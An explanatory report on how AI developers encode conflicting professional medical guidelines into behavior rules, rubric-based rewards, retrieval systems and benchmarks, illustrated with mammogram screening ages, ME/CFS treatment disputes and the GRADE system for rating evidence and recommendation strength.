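# Turning conflicting professional guidelines into rules and tests for AI models

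## What does it mean to build a model's behavior from professional guidelines?

AI developers use professional guidelines to decide how a model should answer questions in a field such as medicine, and to judge its answers. A medical society or public body publishes advice for doctors. The developer turns some of that advice into instructions and training material, and later checks the model's answers against published advice or physicians' opinions. Lawyers, accountants and psychotherapists also have conflicting guidelines, but this report focuses mainly on medicine because its guidelines, methods of grading evidence and AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are the best documented.

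A 42-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. Screening mammograms are breast X-rays given to women without symptoms to catch cancer early. Respected organizations have answered her question differently. The model still has to reply, and the people who built it have decided, perhaps without ever discussing it, whose advice she hears and whether she is told about the disagreement.

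OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) gave the figure as one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or a little over 200 million. Doctors also disagree about when to start mammograms, but each doctor sees a limited number of patients, and a patient who doubts one doctor can try another. If one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's weekly health users asked when to start, that would be 30,000 people a week, and a single rule could shape every reply.

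### From studies to a recommendation

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a professional or public body recommends how to care for a defined group of patients. The standard definition, from the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), also requires that the recommendations be informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A systematic review uses methods chosen in advance to find, select, assess and summarize the relevant studies on one specific question, according to the definition repeated in *High Blood Pressure for Health Professionals*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). For advice on breast cancer screening, those studies might compare women who went for mammograms with women who did not.

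A review can estimate how many deaths screening prevents and how many false alarms it causes, but a panel of people has to judge how many false alarms are worth one prevented death. The panel then publishes its recommendations, each a single statement of what to do, for whom and under what conditions. In *Breast Cancer* (2024), for example, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on preventive care, recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 and grades that advice B. Other American bodies held different positions at the time, as the trade publication Targeted Oncology noted in *USPSTF Lowers Age for Recommended Breast Cancer Screening to 40*.

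### From the recommendation to a score

Suppose a developer adopts the Task Force's advice and needs somewhere to write it down. One option is a behavior specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its contents as of March: hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, and short examples of good and bad answers. The public document deliberately omits many finer distinctions in the company's internal policies. Advice on mammograms at 42 is about that specific, so it would more likely appear in a detailed internal guide. In either place, it would be a behavior rule, which is one instruction for a type of situation. The rule might read, "If a woman between 40 and 74 asks about routine mammograms, advise one every two years." This wording already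 leaves out the grade that the Task Force gave its recommendation.

A written rule doesn't change a model's behavior until the model is trained to follow it. One method is imitation, in which people or another model write answers that follow the rule and the model learns to produce similar ones. The other is reward, in which the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

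The scoring can use a rubric. A criterion is one statement to check an answer against, such as "advises emergency care," and a rubric is the full list of criteria for an answer, with points for each. Since people can't grade every answer by hand, developers often leave the checking to an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers against the rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the arithmetic that turns the judge's verdicts into a reward:

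$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight of that criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earned. In their experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them. In the version that used this formula, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

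With those weights, an invented rubric for the 42-year-old's question could look like this. Answer A tells her that medical bodies disagree and helps her decide, while Answer B tells her to start now.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a mammogram every two years, starting now | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains false alarms | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks about family history | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
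| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.63** | **0.74** |

B scores higher, even though it never asks about her family. A developer who had read a different guideline might replace the rubric's top line with "presents the starting age as her own decision." With that change, A scores 1.00 and B falls to 0.37, although the answers are identical to before. Training therefore pushes the model toward B under the first rubric and toward A under the second.

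Developers use the same arithmetic for testing. HealthBench, for instance, pairs 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics and summarizes a model's performance across them in a score. An evaluation's ground truth is whatever it treats as the correct answer. That can be a fact about the world, such as a patient's blood type, but for the 42-year-old it is whatever the person who wrote that top line had in mind.

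### Where the choice of source slips in

Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library for the passages that best match a question and the model writes its answer from them. The system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) searches only the guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), so its builders chose the source before anyone asked a question. A prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) requires the model to answer only from the guideline sections it receives and to report that it found no guidance if none of them are relevant. This is a sound defense against invented medical advice, but it also means that the 42-year-old gets the view of whichever body's guidelines are in the library.

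Adding more guidelines to the library does not solve this problem. Chen (2026) writes in *ARCagent* that such systems "fail silently" when guidelines contradict each other. The search returns the most relevant passage, and the reply doesn't mention that another guideline in the library gives different advice. Giving the model both passages may not help either. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that contradictory guidelines can mislead even the strongest models.

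Chen's remedy is a conflict registry, a maintained list of questions on which sources disagree, with each source's position. When a question touches an entry and the retrieved passages diverge, the system instructs the model to attribute both positions. On Chen's own test questions about conflicting guidelines, the underlying model scored 87.6% with no retrieval, 86.2% with a simpler retrieval-first version and 92.5% with the full system. The drop to 86.2% may be noise, but the simpler retrieval did not solve the problem. The full system also moves passages about the conflict down the ranking, out of users' sight, unless the wording of the question matches a list of trigger phrases. A patient who asks vaguely what might help may therefore never learn that there is a dispute.

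The people who write the criteria also make choices. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties, who had reviewed over 700,000 sample answers by June. Their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. A breast radiologist and a family doctor could write defensible but contradictory criteria for the 42-year-old's question. Which one ends up in the rubric may depend on which doctor happened to be assigned that conversation.

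Sometimes language models write the rubric instead of physicians. Gunjal and colleagues had them write 7 to 20 criteria per question, based on a reference answer that stood in for an expert. In one comparison, a model trained on rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 34.8% for human-written rubrics. So the reference answer adds information to training, presumably including whichever guideline its author followed. In the version of the method that did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark instead of using the formula above, so the judge decides how much the line about starting age should count.

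*ConRub-Med* (2026) describes another approach, in which several models propose criteria independently and the method looks for agreement between them. This reduces the effect of any single model's quirks. It is less clear that it would help with mammograms, because models with similar training data could agree on a position just because it is the most widely published.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse

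A model can answer a guideline question badly because the sources disagree, because they agree but have little evidence behind them, or because the model fails to follow a clear source.

Medical bodies disagree about how to treat ME/CFS, a chronic illness that exertion makes worse. As Chen recounts, NICE reversed its earlier guideline and now rules out graded exercise therapy (fixed, stepwise increases in activity) and cognitive behavioral therapy as primary treatments. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, reports a short-term benefit from the cognitive therapy. The two bodies interpret data from the same trial differently. Guidelines that recommend different actions for the same kind of patient are discordant. Training a model to "follow the guidelines" won't resolve the conflict, because the model could follow either one perfectly, so somebody has to choose between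 them or write a rule for presenting both.

The USPSTF judges the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits of mammograms after 75 against the harms. Targeted Oncology reported another position in 2024, that women over 75 may stop having mammograms after making the decision with their doctor. These positions don't contradict each other. The problem is a lack of certainty of evidence, meaning confidence that the estimated effect of an action is close to the true one. A model would be wrong to give a 78-year-old a firm yes or no, and a search for conflicting guidelines would not catch that error.

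A model can fail to follow professional guidelines even when they are clear. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 test of OpenAI's consumer health tool. In one case, a 36-year-old with asthma had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The researchers' correct answer, for which they cited an American and a British asthma guideline, was to go to the emergency department. The tool chose a less urgent option in 28 of 32 runs. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

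The announcement's main finding, that the tool underrated more than half of the emergencies, comes from 64 runs of only two scenarios, and the asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool had no misses in 128 runs of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The prompt also required an answer of one of four letters, which ruled out a clarifying question, and OpenAI has since released newer models. But nobody involved doubted what the asthma patient should do, so the failure was the model's. According to OpenAI, a model may depart from its specification because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the wrong thing, misses rare situations, or generalizes in unintended ways.

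The same researchers also found cases that the guidelines did not settle as clearly. Three physicians classified every case independently and then agreed on an answer. When a case fell between two neighboring levels of urgency, they accepted both, so ground truth can include more than one answer.

Many tests give a single score, which can hide whether a model doesn't know a recommendation or knows it but doesn't give it. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, mostly national ones from nine countries and regions, and generated a conversation around each. They cut the conversation off just before the doctor would have given the advice and let the model continue. An AI judge then marked whether the reply contained the recommendation. The eight models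 tested, all from 2024 and 2025, recognized 71% to 90% of the recommendations when these appeared in a conversation but gave only 22% to 63% of them unprompted.

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them, and much of it probably is. But a model would also get a 0 for following another country's guideline, or for declining to give a definite answer where the evidence is poor. Following another country's guideline should be rarer because the conversations were supposed to reflect the country each recommendation came from. The judge was asked to look for only one recommendation, so someone would have to compare the failed replies with the other guidelines on the same question to find out how rare it was.

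## Why do guidelines on the same question disagree?

Before it makes a recommendation, a panel has to choose which studies to include, how far to trust them, which outcomes matter, how much harm a benefit is worth and whom the advice is for. Two careful panels can differ on any of these choices, and new evidence can settle only the ones about facts.

### Where panels part ways

A panel's rules about which studies to consider can determine what it recommends. Many commenters on the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) draft advice wanted it to recommend an extra MRI or ultrasound scan for women with dense breasts, whose tumors are harder to see on a mammogram. According to the USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024), its review excluded studies that reported only how many cancers a test found. A test can find more cancers without helping anyone if the extra cancers would never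 have caused harm. No study of the extra scans met the panel's standard for showing a benefit, so it called the evidence insufficient. Yet one trial had reported that adding MRI cut the number of invasive cancers appearing between screenings from 4.7 to 2.2 per 1,000 women invited. A panel that accepted this as a sign of benefit could reasonably have recommended adding MRI.

Panels may also admit the same study and read it differently, as happened with the main trial in the ME/CFS dispute described below.

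Guidelines on the same question can disagree because specialties tend to focus on different harms. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* compares 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs also used to protect the heart and kidneys. The diabetes guidelines focus on ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, and typically recommend stopping the drug when ketosis, which can lead to it, appears. Cardiologists suspend the drug mainly for low blood pressure with symptoms. Kidney specialists monitor potassium and kidney function, but they expect an early, reversible dip in function and don't consider it a reason to stop the drug.

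Even panels that count the same outcomes can weigh them differently. In 2016 the USPSTF recommended routine mammograms only from age 50. Its chairman, Albert Siu, said that women who "place a higher value on the potential benefit than the potential harms" could start in their 40s (Healio, *USPSTF breast cancer screening recommendations remain unchanged despite controversy*, 2016). No trial could prove such a woman wrong, because her choice depends on how much she values each outcome.

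Panels also write for particular patients and budgets. *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk* (Chapman, Breslin and colleagues, 2024) points out that heart disease guidelines from Australia, England and the United States rely on similar evidence but differ on who should take preventive drugs. NICE considers cost because Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has to pay for what NICE recommends. The USPSTF has a long-standing policy of keeping cost out of its grades. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains that it does so because a grade of A or B obliges most American insurers to cover a service without charging the patient.

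Some guidelines disagree only because one is older than the other. From 2010, the American Cancer Society told men at average risk to talk with their doctors about the PSA test, a blood test that can point to prostate cancer. On November 12, 2026, it announced that it now recommends regular testing (American Cancer Society, 2026). *New guideline urges routine prostate cancer screening for middle-aged men* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that the new advice is a test every two years from age 50 to 69. The Society cited a better understanding of the test's benefits and new ways to limit its harms, such as repeating the test after a high result or adding an MRI scan before deciding on a biopsy. A model trained on text from before the announcement would still give the old advice.

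A panel's members influence most of these choices. In 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed eight new members to the 16-member US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), including cardiologists and a radiologist. AcademyHealth argues that specialists start from disease and people already at risk, whereas the Task Force is supposed to ask whether a service does more good than harm to healthy people. The American Medical Association also called the new membership a significant departure and wants primary care to remain central.

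Financial conflicts of interest are a separate worry. The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026), citing records obtained by The New York Times, reports that four of the eight new members received waivers letting them keep such conflicts. AcademyHealth, citing documents obtained by the news site STAT, reports that all 16 members serve under conflict waivers. The two counts may cover different kinds of conflict. It is too early to tell whether any of this will change the advice, because the new panel's predecessors drafted all three recommendations on its first agenda, in November 2026. That agenda did not include breast cancer screening, so the 2024 advice on it still stands.

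### When should a woman at average risk start mammograms?

The 42-year-old who asked the chatbot about mammograms could get five different answers.

| Organization | Starting age | Interval | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF | 40 | Every two years | Evidence insufficient from 75 |
| American Cancer Society | 45, or from 40 if she wishes | Yearly to 54, then every two years or yearly | When she is in poor health or unlikely to live 10 more years |
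| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | Offer at 40, start by 50 | Every one or two years | Not before 75, then her decision with her doctor |
| American College of Radiology (ACR) | 40 | Yearly | No age limit, unless severe illness shortens life expectancy |
| NHS in England | 50 | Every three years | 71 |

The four American rows are based on the USPSTF's 2024 statement, which also summarizes other bodies' advice. The radiologists' own page, ACR's *Mammography Saves Lives*, gives the same starting age and interval. In July 2026, *When should you get a mammogram?* (Neergaard, 2026) still listed American groups with starting ages of 40 and 45, and one that had recently chosen 50. The English row is the NHS program's long-standing policy.

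The Task Force's case for starting screening at 40 begins with trials that enrolled their first participants more than 30 to 40 years ago. No newer trial includes an unscreened group. When researchers pooled nine trials, screening women aged 39 to 49 appeared to cut breast cancer deaths by 8%, but the margin of error ran from a 25% cut to a 2% rise. None of the trials showed a difference in deaths from all causes.

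No trial comparing starting ages has reported deaths or illness, so the panel used six computer models. The models estimated that screening every two years from age 40 instead of 50 would prevent 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over their lifetimes, or 1.8 per 1,000 Black women. It would also lead to two more cases per 1,000 women of overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have threatened the woman's health. False alarms would rise by about 500, or 60%, to 1,376 per 1,000 women (one woman can have several). That is roughly 400 more false alarms for each additional death prevented. The panel also cited a rise in new cases among women in their 40s, which averaged 2% a year from 2015 to 2019.

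In 2015, the American Cancer Society chose 45 as the starting age for regular mammograms, largely because a woman's risk of breast cancer in her late 40s is closer to her risk in her early 50s than to her risk in her early 40s. The American College of Radiology has long argued that yearly screening from 40 prevents the most deaths. The English program has to weigh each extra round of screening against other uses of the same money.

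Part of this disagreement is about facts. No trial has compared death rates under yearly and two-yearly screening. A Finnish trial compared yearly with three-yearly invitations for women in their 40s and found similar death rates. However, an observational study found that premenopausal women who had mammograms every two years were 28% more likely to have an advanced cancer at diagnosis than those who had them yearly. That would support the Cancer Society's yearly interval for younger women, but the result was barely significant, and the researchers had compared several groups without correcting for multiple comparisons. Screening models also give different estimates of overdiagnosis, from 4 to 37 cases per 1,000 women screened every two years between ages 40 and 74. Better studies could reduce the uncertainty on all of these points.

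Even if every panel accepted the same figures of 1.3 fewer deaths, 500 more false alarms and two more overdiagnoses, they could still choose different ages. The figures don't determine how many frightened women and needless biopsies are acceptable to prevent one death. The same is true of the screening interval. Yearly screening from 40 to 74 produces about 50% more false alarms and overdiagnoses than two-yearly screening, according to the models' estimates. The USPSTF prefers the longer interval because it yields more benefit per mammogram and per harm. An organization that looked mainly at the total number of deaths prevented would choose yearly screening, even if it accepted the same estimates.

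The Task Force lowered the starting age for screening from 50 to 40 for reasons that mixed facts with values. It cited the rising number of cases and new modeling. But it also noted that it had concluded in the past, as it did in 2024, that benefits outweigh harms for women in their 40s. It changed its view of whether the benefit was large enough to recommend screening to all of them instead of leaving the decision to each woman. New data can change the estimate of the benefit, but deciding how large it must be is a value judgment.

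The 2024 statement lists the American Academy of Family Physicians as a supporter of the USPSTF's 2016 advice, under which the 42-year-old would decide for herself. The list came out in the same document as the new advice, before the academy could respond to the final version, so this may not be a fifth American position.

### Exercise and talking therapy for ME/CFS

The dispute over ME/CFS is more about what one trial showed. PACE, a British trial published in 2011, assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care alone or with cognitive behavioral therapy, graded exercise therapy, or pacing, which means staying within one's limits. After a year, patients in the behavioral therapy and exercise groups reported less fatigue and better physical function, on average, than those who had specialist care alone.

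In 2007 NICE recommended both graded exercise and cognitive behavioral therapy. Its 2021 guideline told doctors not to offer graded exercise and allowed cognitive behavioral therapy only to help patients manage their symptoms, not as a cure. The committee rated the evidence for both treatments as low or very low quality. Patients in these trials knew which treatment they were getting, and the main results were their own ratings, so hope or a wish to please the therapist could have raised the scores. The PACE trial also did not require participants to have post-exertional malaise, the worsening after effort that NICE now treats as essential to the diagnosis, so some of them may have had a different illness. The committee also gave weight to patients who described getting worse after exercise programs, although PACE had recorded few serious reactions in any group.

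IQWiG found a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioral therapy in the same trial, PACE. To do so, it had to accept that the people in the trial were similar enough to people with ME/CFS and that participants' own ratings should count. Both judgments are defensible. Only patients can report how tired they feel, and they always know when they are receiving a talking therapy. A panel that dismissed every trial that relied on patients' ratings and couldn't conceal the treatment from them would have to dismiss most research on psychotherapy.

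The two bodies disagree less about this therapy than a summary suggests. NICE says the therapy isn't a cure but lets patients have it, and a therapy can bring a short-term benefit without being a cure. They disagree more about how much to trust PACE, and this is harder to settle because the disease has no single definition. Chen counts six diagnostic frameworks in current use, published between 1991 and 2021. Results from patients who qualified under one may not apply to patients who qualify under another.

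A trial that admitted only people with post-exertional malaise and measured how active they were as well as how they felt could resolve much of this disagreement. It would not fully settle how to weigh an average improvement against the chance of making some patients much worse.

### How often guidelines disagree

The most detailed count comes from heart disease prevention. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, collected 581 recommendations from 26 guidelines by 15 organizations. They grouped recommendations that answered the same clinical question into 124 clusters. Within each cluster, they compared the advice, the people it applied to, its strength, and its stated level of evidence.

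The recommendations agreed in content in 44 of the 124 clusters (35%). These clusters counted as consistent even when the evidence behind them was weak or conflicting. Only four of them also had a large body of high-level evidence. In one of the four, the guidelines advised against routinely prescribing fibrates, a type of cholesterol drug, just to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. In 29 of the 44, the guidelines agreed although the evidence conflicted, so agreement is not a reliable sign that a question is settled.

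Bredehorst and colleagues rated the inconsistency high in 11 of the other 80 clusters, moderate in 12 and low in 57. One highly inconsistent cluster concerned statins, the most common cholesterol drugs, for people aged 75 and over. One guideline suggested considering them for people without diabetes whose ten-year risk was at least 7.5%, while another found too little evidence to judge.

Even a disagreement with a low rating can matter to a patient. The researchers gave a low rating to a cluster in which some guidelines start blood pressure drugs at a systolic reading (the upper number) of 130 and others at 140. Someone with a reading of 135 and a raised overall risk could get a prescription at one clinic but not at another. Guidelines disagreed on 9% to 65% of these questions, depending on how low a rating still counts as disagreement.

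Poor methods don't explain much of the disagreement, since the reviewers rated the methods of 21 of the 26 guidelines as very good. The percentages exclude 136 topics that only one guideline covered. They also come only from heart disease prevention, so a developer shouldn't assume the same rate in another field, such as dermatology.

The Chinese study of SGLT2 inhibitors shows how much the number of conflicts depends on the definition of a conflict. Its software found 2,594 pairs of conflicting rules in the 12 guidelines. Only 37 pairs gave incompatible instructions for exactly the same patients, such as continuing or stopping the drug in people on dialysis. In another 115 pairs, one rule covers a broad group and the other covers a smaller group within it. The remaining 2,442 pairs conflict only when one patient fits two separate rules. For example, one rule recommends the drug for diabetes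 with kidney disease, while another forbids it for people with symptoms of low blood pressure. A patient with all of these conditions needs a decision, but many doctors would call the second rule an exception to the first. Only the 37 pairs clearly fit the definition of discordant guidelines.

### Four types of conflict

For someone writing a behavior rule, it helps to sort conflicts by what would resolve them.

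| Type | What differs | What would resolve it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Beliefs about what happens to patients | Better evidence | Whether PACE shows that cognitive behavioral therapy helps people with ME/CFS |
| Value-based | The weight given to benefits and harms | A decision about priorities, often the patient's own | Whether 1.3 fewer deaths are worth 500 more false alarms |
| Jurisdictional | The country or health system the advice is for | Knowing where the patient gets care | Routine mammograms from 50 in England and from 40 under the USPSTF's advice |
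| Outdated | The date of the advice | Finding the current version | The American Cancer Society's old and new advice on PSA tests |

Panel membership and financial interests can change how a panel reads the evidence or weighs a harm, so they are a reason to examine its reasoning more closely. They don't have a separate row in the table because the resulting conflict is still factual or value-based.

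A single dispute can belong to several types. If the 42-year-old lives in Leeds, the model can infer from her location that the NHS won't routinely invite her for another eight years, but not whether a mammogram now would be good for her. If she lives in Chicago, the NHS policy is irrelevant and the USPSTF's 2016 advice is out of date, but the American bodies still disagree. Whether she should go every year or every two years is partly a factual question, which a trial could help answer. The choice between starting now and waiting until 45 depends more on how she feels about false alarms.

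## How are guidelines graded, and what do the grades permit?

Guideline panels usually grade each recommendation so that doctors can tell advice that suits almost everyone from advice that many patients could sensibly refuse. Developers need the grades too, because instructing a model to advise a mammogram every two years is reasonable if nearly every informed woman would want one, but makes the model overconfident if a large minority would not.

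The most widely used system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group has been developing since 2000. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes its defining feature as judging the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Many older systems combined the two judgments. The strength of a recommendation is how confident a panel is that an action does more good than harm for nearly everyone it covers.

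### How a panel rates the evidence

A panel first defines its question by specifying the patients, the treatment or test, what it will be compared with, and the outcomes patients would care about. It labels each outcome "critical" or "important but not critical". After a systematic review finds the studies, the panel or its reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, because the same trials can be reliable on deaths but unreliable on quality of life.

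The first rating depends on the type of study. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a streamlined version in which randomized trials start at high certainty. Studies without randomization start at low, because people who choose a treatment tend to differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons the panel can then lower the rating and three reasons it can raise it.

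| Reason | Direction | What the panel asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Did flaws in the studies push the result one way? |
| Inconsistency | Down | Do the studies disagree for no clear reason? |
| Indirectness | Down | Did they cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question? |
| Imprecision | Down | Is the margin of error wide enough to change the decision? |
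| Publication bias | Down | Are unfavorable results probably missing? |
| Large effect | Up | Is the effect too big for bias alone to explain? |
| Dose-response | Up | Does more of the treatment bring more of the effect? |
| Opposing confounding | Up | Would the remaining differences between groups have hidden the effect instead of creating it? |

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. The final certainty rating is high, moderate, low or very low. At high certainty, the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is substantially different.

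The starting levels have an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. Only people who have a colonoscopy can be injured by one, so researchers can count the injuries without a comparison group. Guyatt and colleagues cite a database study of more than 97,000 outpatients, which found 1.64 cases of serious bleeding and 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000 procedures. They consider these figures as free of bias as those from a rigorous trial.

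### One body of evidence, step by step

The nine pooled trials of mammograms for women aged 39 to 49 show how the ratings work. The outcome is death from breast cancer. The judgments below are illustrative and don't come from any panel.

| Step | Judgment | Certainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Randomized trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Women knew whether they were in the screening group, but this probably had little effect on deaths | High |
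| Inconsistency | Assume that the trials roughly agree | High |
| Indirectness | Cancer treatment has improved in the decades since the trials began | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The margin of error runs from a 25% cut in deaths to a 2% rise | Low |
| Publication bias | Large screening trials are hard to hide | Low |

Another panel could make several of these judgments differently. A doctor has to decide whether cancer caused a death, so a strict panel might also lower the rating for bias and rate the certainty very low. A more lenient panel might decide that better treatment hasn't changed the value of early detection much, and rate the certainty moderate. The difference between low and moderate matters most, because *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

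The panel would also rate the evidence on false alarms. Only a woman who has a mammogram can have a false alarm from one, so by the colonoscopy reasoning, good clinic records could provide high certainty about how common they are. The overall rating for a decision is the lowest rating among its critical outcomes. Because the evidence on deaths is rated low, the overall rating is also low, however good the records are.

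The USPSTF, which uses its own grading system and also relied on computer models, expressed moderate certainty about the net benefit of screening. It assessed women aged 40 to 74 as one group, although the trial evidence is better for the older women.

### From certainty to strength

According to *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013), four considerations determine the strength of a recommendation: the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values, and cost. To account for those values, a panel needs to know how much patients typically care about each outcome and how much they differ from one another.

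Their invented example of a strong recommendation is a rehabilitation program for people who recently had a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. There is high certainty that the program reduces hospital stays, and moderate certainty that it reduces deaths and improves daily life. The main drawback is inconvenience, which the panel expects nearly all patients to accept. Savings from shorter hospital care offset much of the program's cost.

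The mammogram example would probably get a conditional (or "weak") recommendation under GRADE, because the certainty of the evidence is low and women differ on how many false alarms they would accept for a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer.

High-certainty evidence doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues describe trials of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer that surgeons can't remove. High-quality evidence showed that the added chemotherapy extended life by a few months but caused more side effects. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, so a panel could reasonably make only a weak recommendation.

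Panels sometimes quantify the values they assume patients hold. An American panel on blood clots assumed that a typical patient would consider preventing one stroke worth three serious gastrointestinal bleeds. When researchers asked people at risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, most said they would accept a 22% risk of bleeding to lower their risk of stroke by 8%. A few would accept only a small risk of bleeding for the same gain, so advice based on the typical answer would be wrong for them.

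Cost varies even more. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a drug whose yearly price equals one nurse's salary in the United States and 20 nurses' salaries in China. Panels in the two countries could agree on every medical fact about the drug and still reasonably give opposite advice.

### What each strength permits

In *GRADE guidelines*, a companion paper with the same series title, Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) explain what the two strengths mean for the people who use them.

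| User | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | All or almost all informed people would make this choice | Most would, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinician | Can spend less time on the decision and more on helping the patient carry it out | Should take time to make sure that the choice fits the patient's values |
| Policy maker | Can adopt it as policy in most situations and consider it for a performance measure | Needs wide debate before making policy and should not measure performance by it |

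A performance measure is a standard for judging the quality of care, such as the share of eligible patients who received a treatment. A low share suggests a problem with care when the treatment is strongly recommended, but it may only mean that doctors followed their patients' preferences when the recommendation is conditional. The American Thoracic Society (ATS) similarly tells its guideline users that adherence to a strong recommendation could serve as a quality criterion, while a conditional recommendation calls for helping each patient reach a decision that fits their values.

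Andrews and colleagues allow one exception. A measure can be based on a conditional recommendation if it assesses how doctors and patients reached the decision, specifically whether the doctor explained the options well and helped the patient choose according to what matters to her. One sign would be the use of a decision aid, a leaflet or program that sets out the options and their likely results.

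They were writing about doctors and hospitals, but a rubric criterion judges a model's answer in much the same way. In the invented rubric for the 42-year-old, the line "advises a mammogram every two years, starting now" had the greatest weight. That line would be fair if the advice were strong. If the advice is conditional, the exception points to a different line, such as "explains what screening could gain and cost her, and helps her decide."

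A rubric leaves even less room for error than a hospital's target. A hospital can aim for 80% and leave the other 20% for patients who have good reasons to refuse. A training reward scores each answer separately, so the model loses points every time it respects such a reason, unless the rubric includes that reason as an exception.

A strong recommendation can support a behavior rule requiring the model to advise the action, except for patients the recommendation doesn't cover. A conditional recommendation supports a rule requiring the model to give the panel's suggestion and explain what might lead someone to choose differently. The model needn't present the options as evenly matched, since a conditional recommendation still favors one.

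When a recommendation is conditional, the model should tell the patient that many people in her position decide otherwise, because copying the guideline's verb won't convey this. Many panels write "we recommend" for strong advice and "we suggest" for conditional advice. In a randomized trial by Andrews and colleagues, none of three pairs of phrases, including this one, was clearly better at conveying strength. If trained guideline users can miss the difference, a patient reading a chatbot's reply probably will too.

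A recommendation's strength also doesn't measure its importance. In its hip fracture guideline, NICE gave low priority to implementing its advice on a particular nail for one type of break, because surgeons already used that nail widely. If a developer gave every strong recommendation the same large weight, much of a rubric's score would depend on things models already get right.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

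In the 1990s, weak evidence from observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause greatly reduced heart disease, and equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Doctors read the guideline panels' advice as strong, and many enthusiastically encouraged their patients to take hormones. Randomized trials later confirmed the cancer risk but found no heart benefit, at least for women well past menopause. Andrews and colleagues argue that a weak recommendation, for or even against the therapy, would have fit the earlier evidence. A rubric from that decade that rewarded recommending hormones would have trained a model to repeat the mistake.

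GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty in the evidence is low or very low, but it allows them in five situations. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

| Situation | Example from Andrews and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A treatment might save someone in mortal danger | Give vitamin K or plasma to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding in the brain |
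| The benefit is uncertain and the harm or cost is certain | Don't screen for cancer with head-to-toe scans |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly less harmful | Treat an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria with antibiotics before radiation or surgery |
| Two options are clearly equally good, and one might be more harmful | Avoid ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in pregnancy |
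| The benefit is modest and the possible harm is catastrophic | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer |

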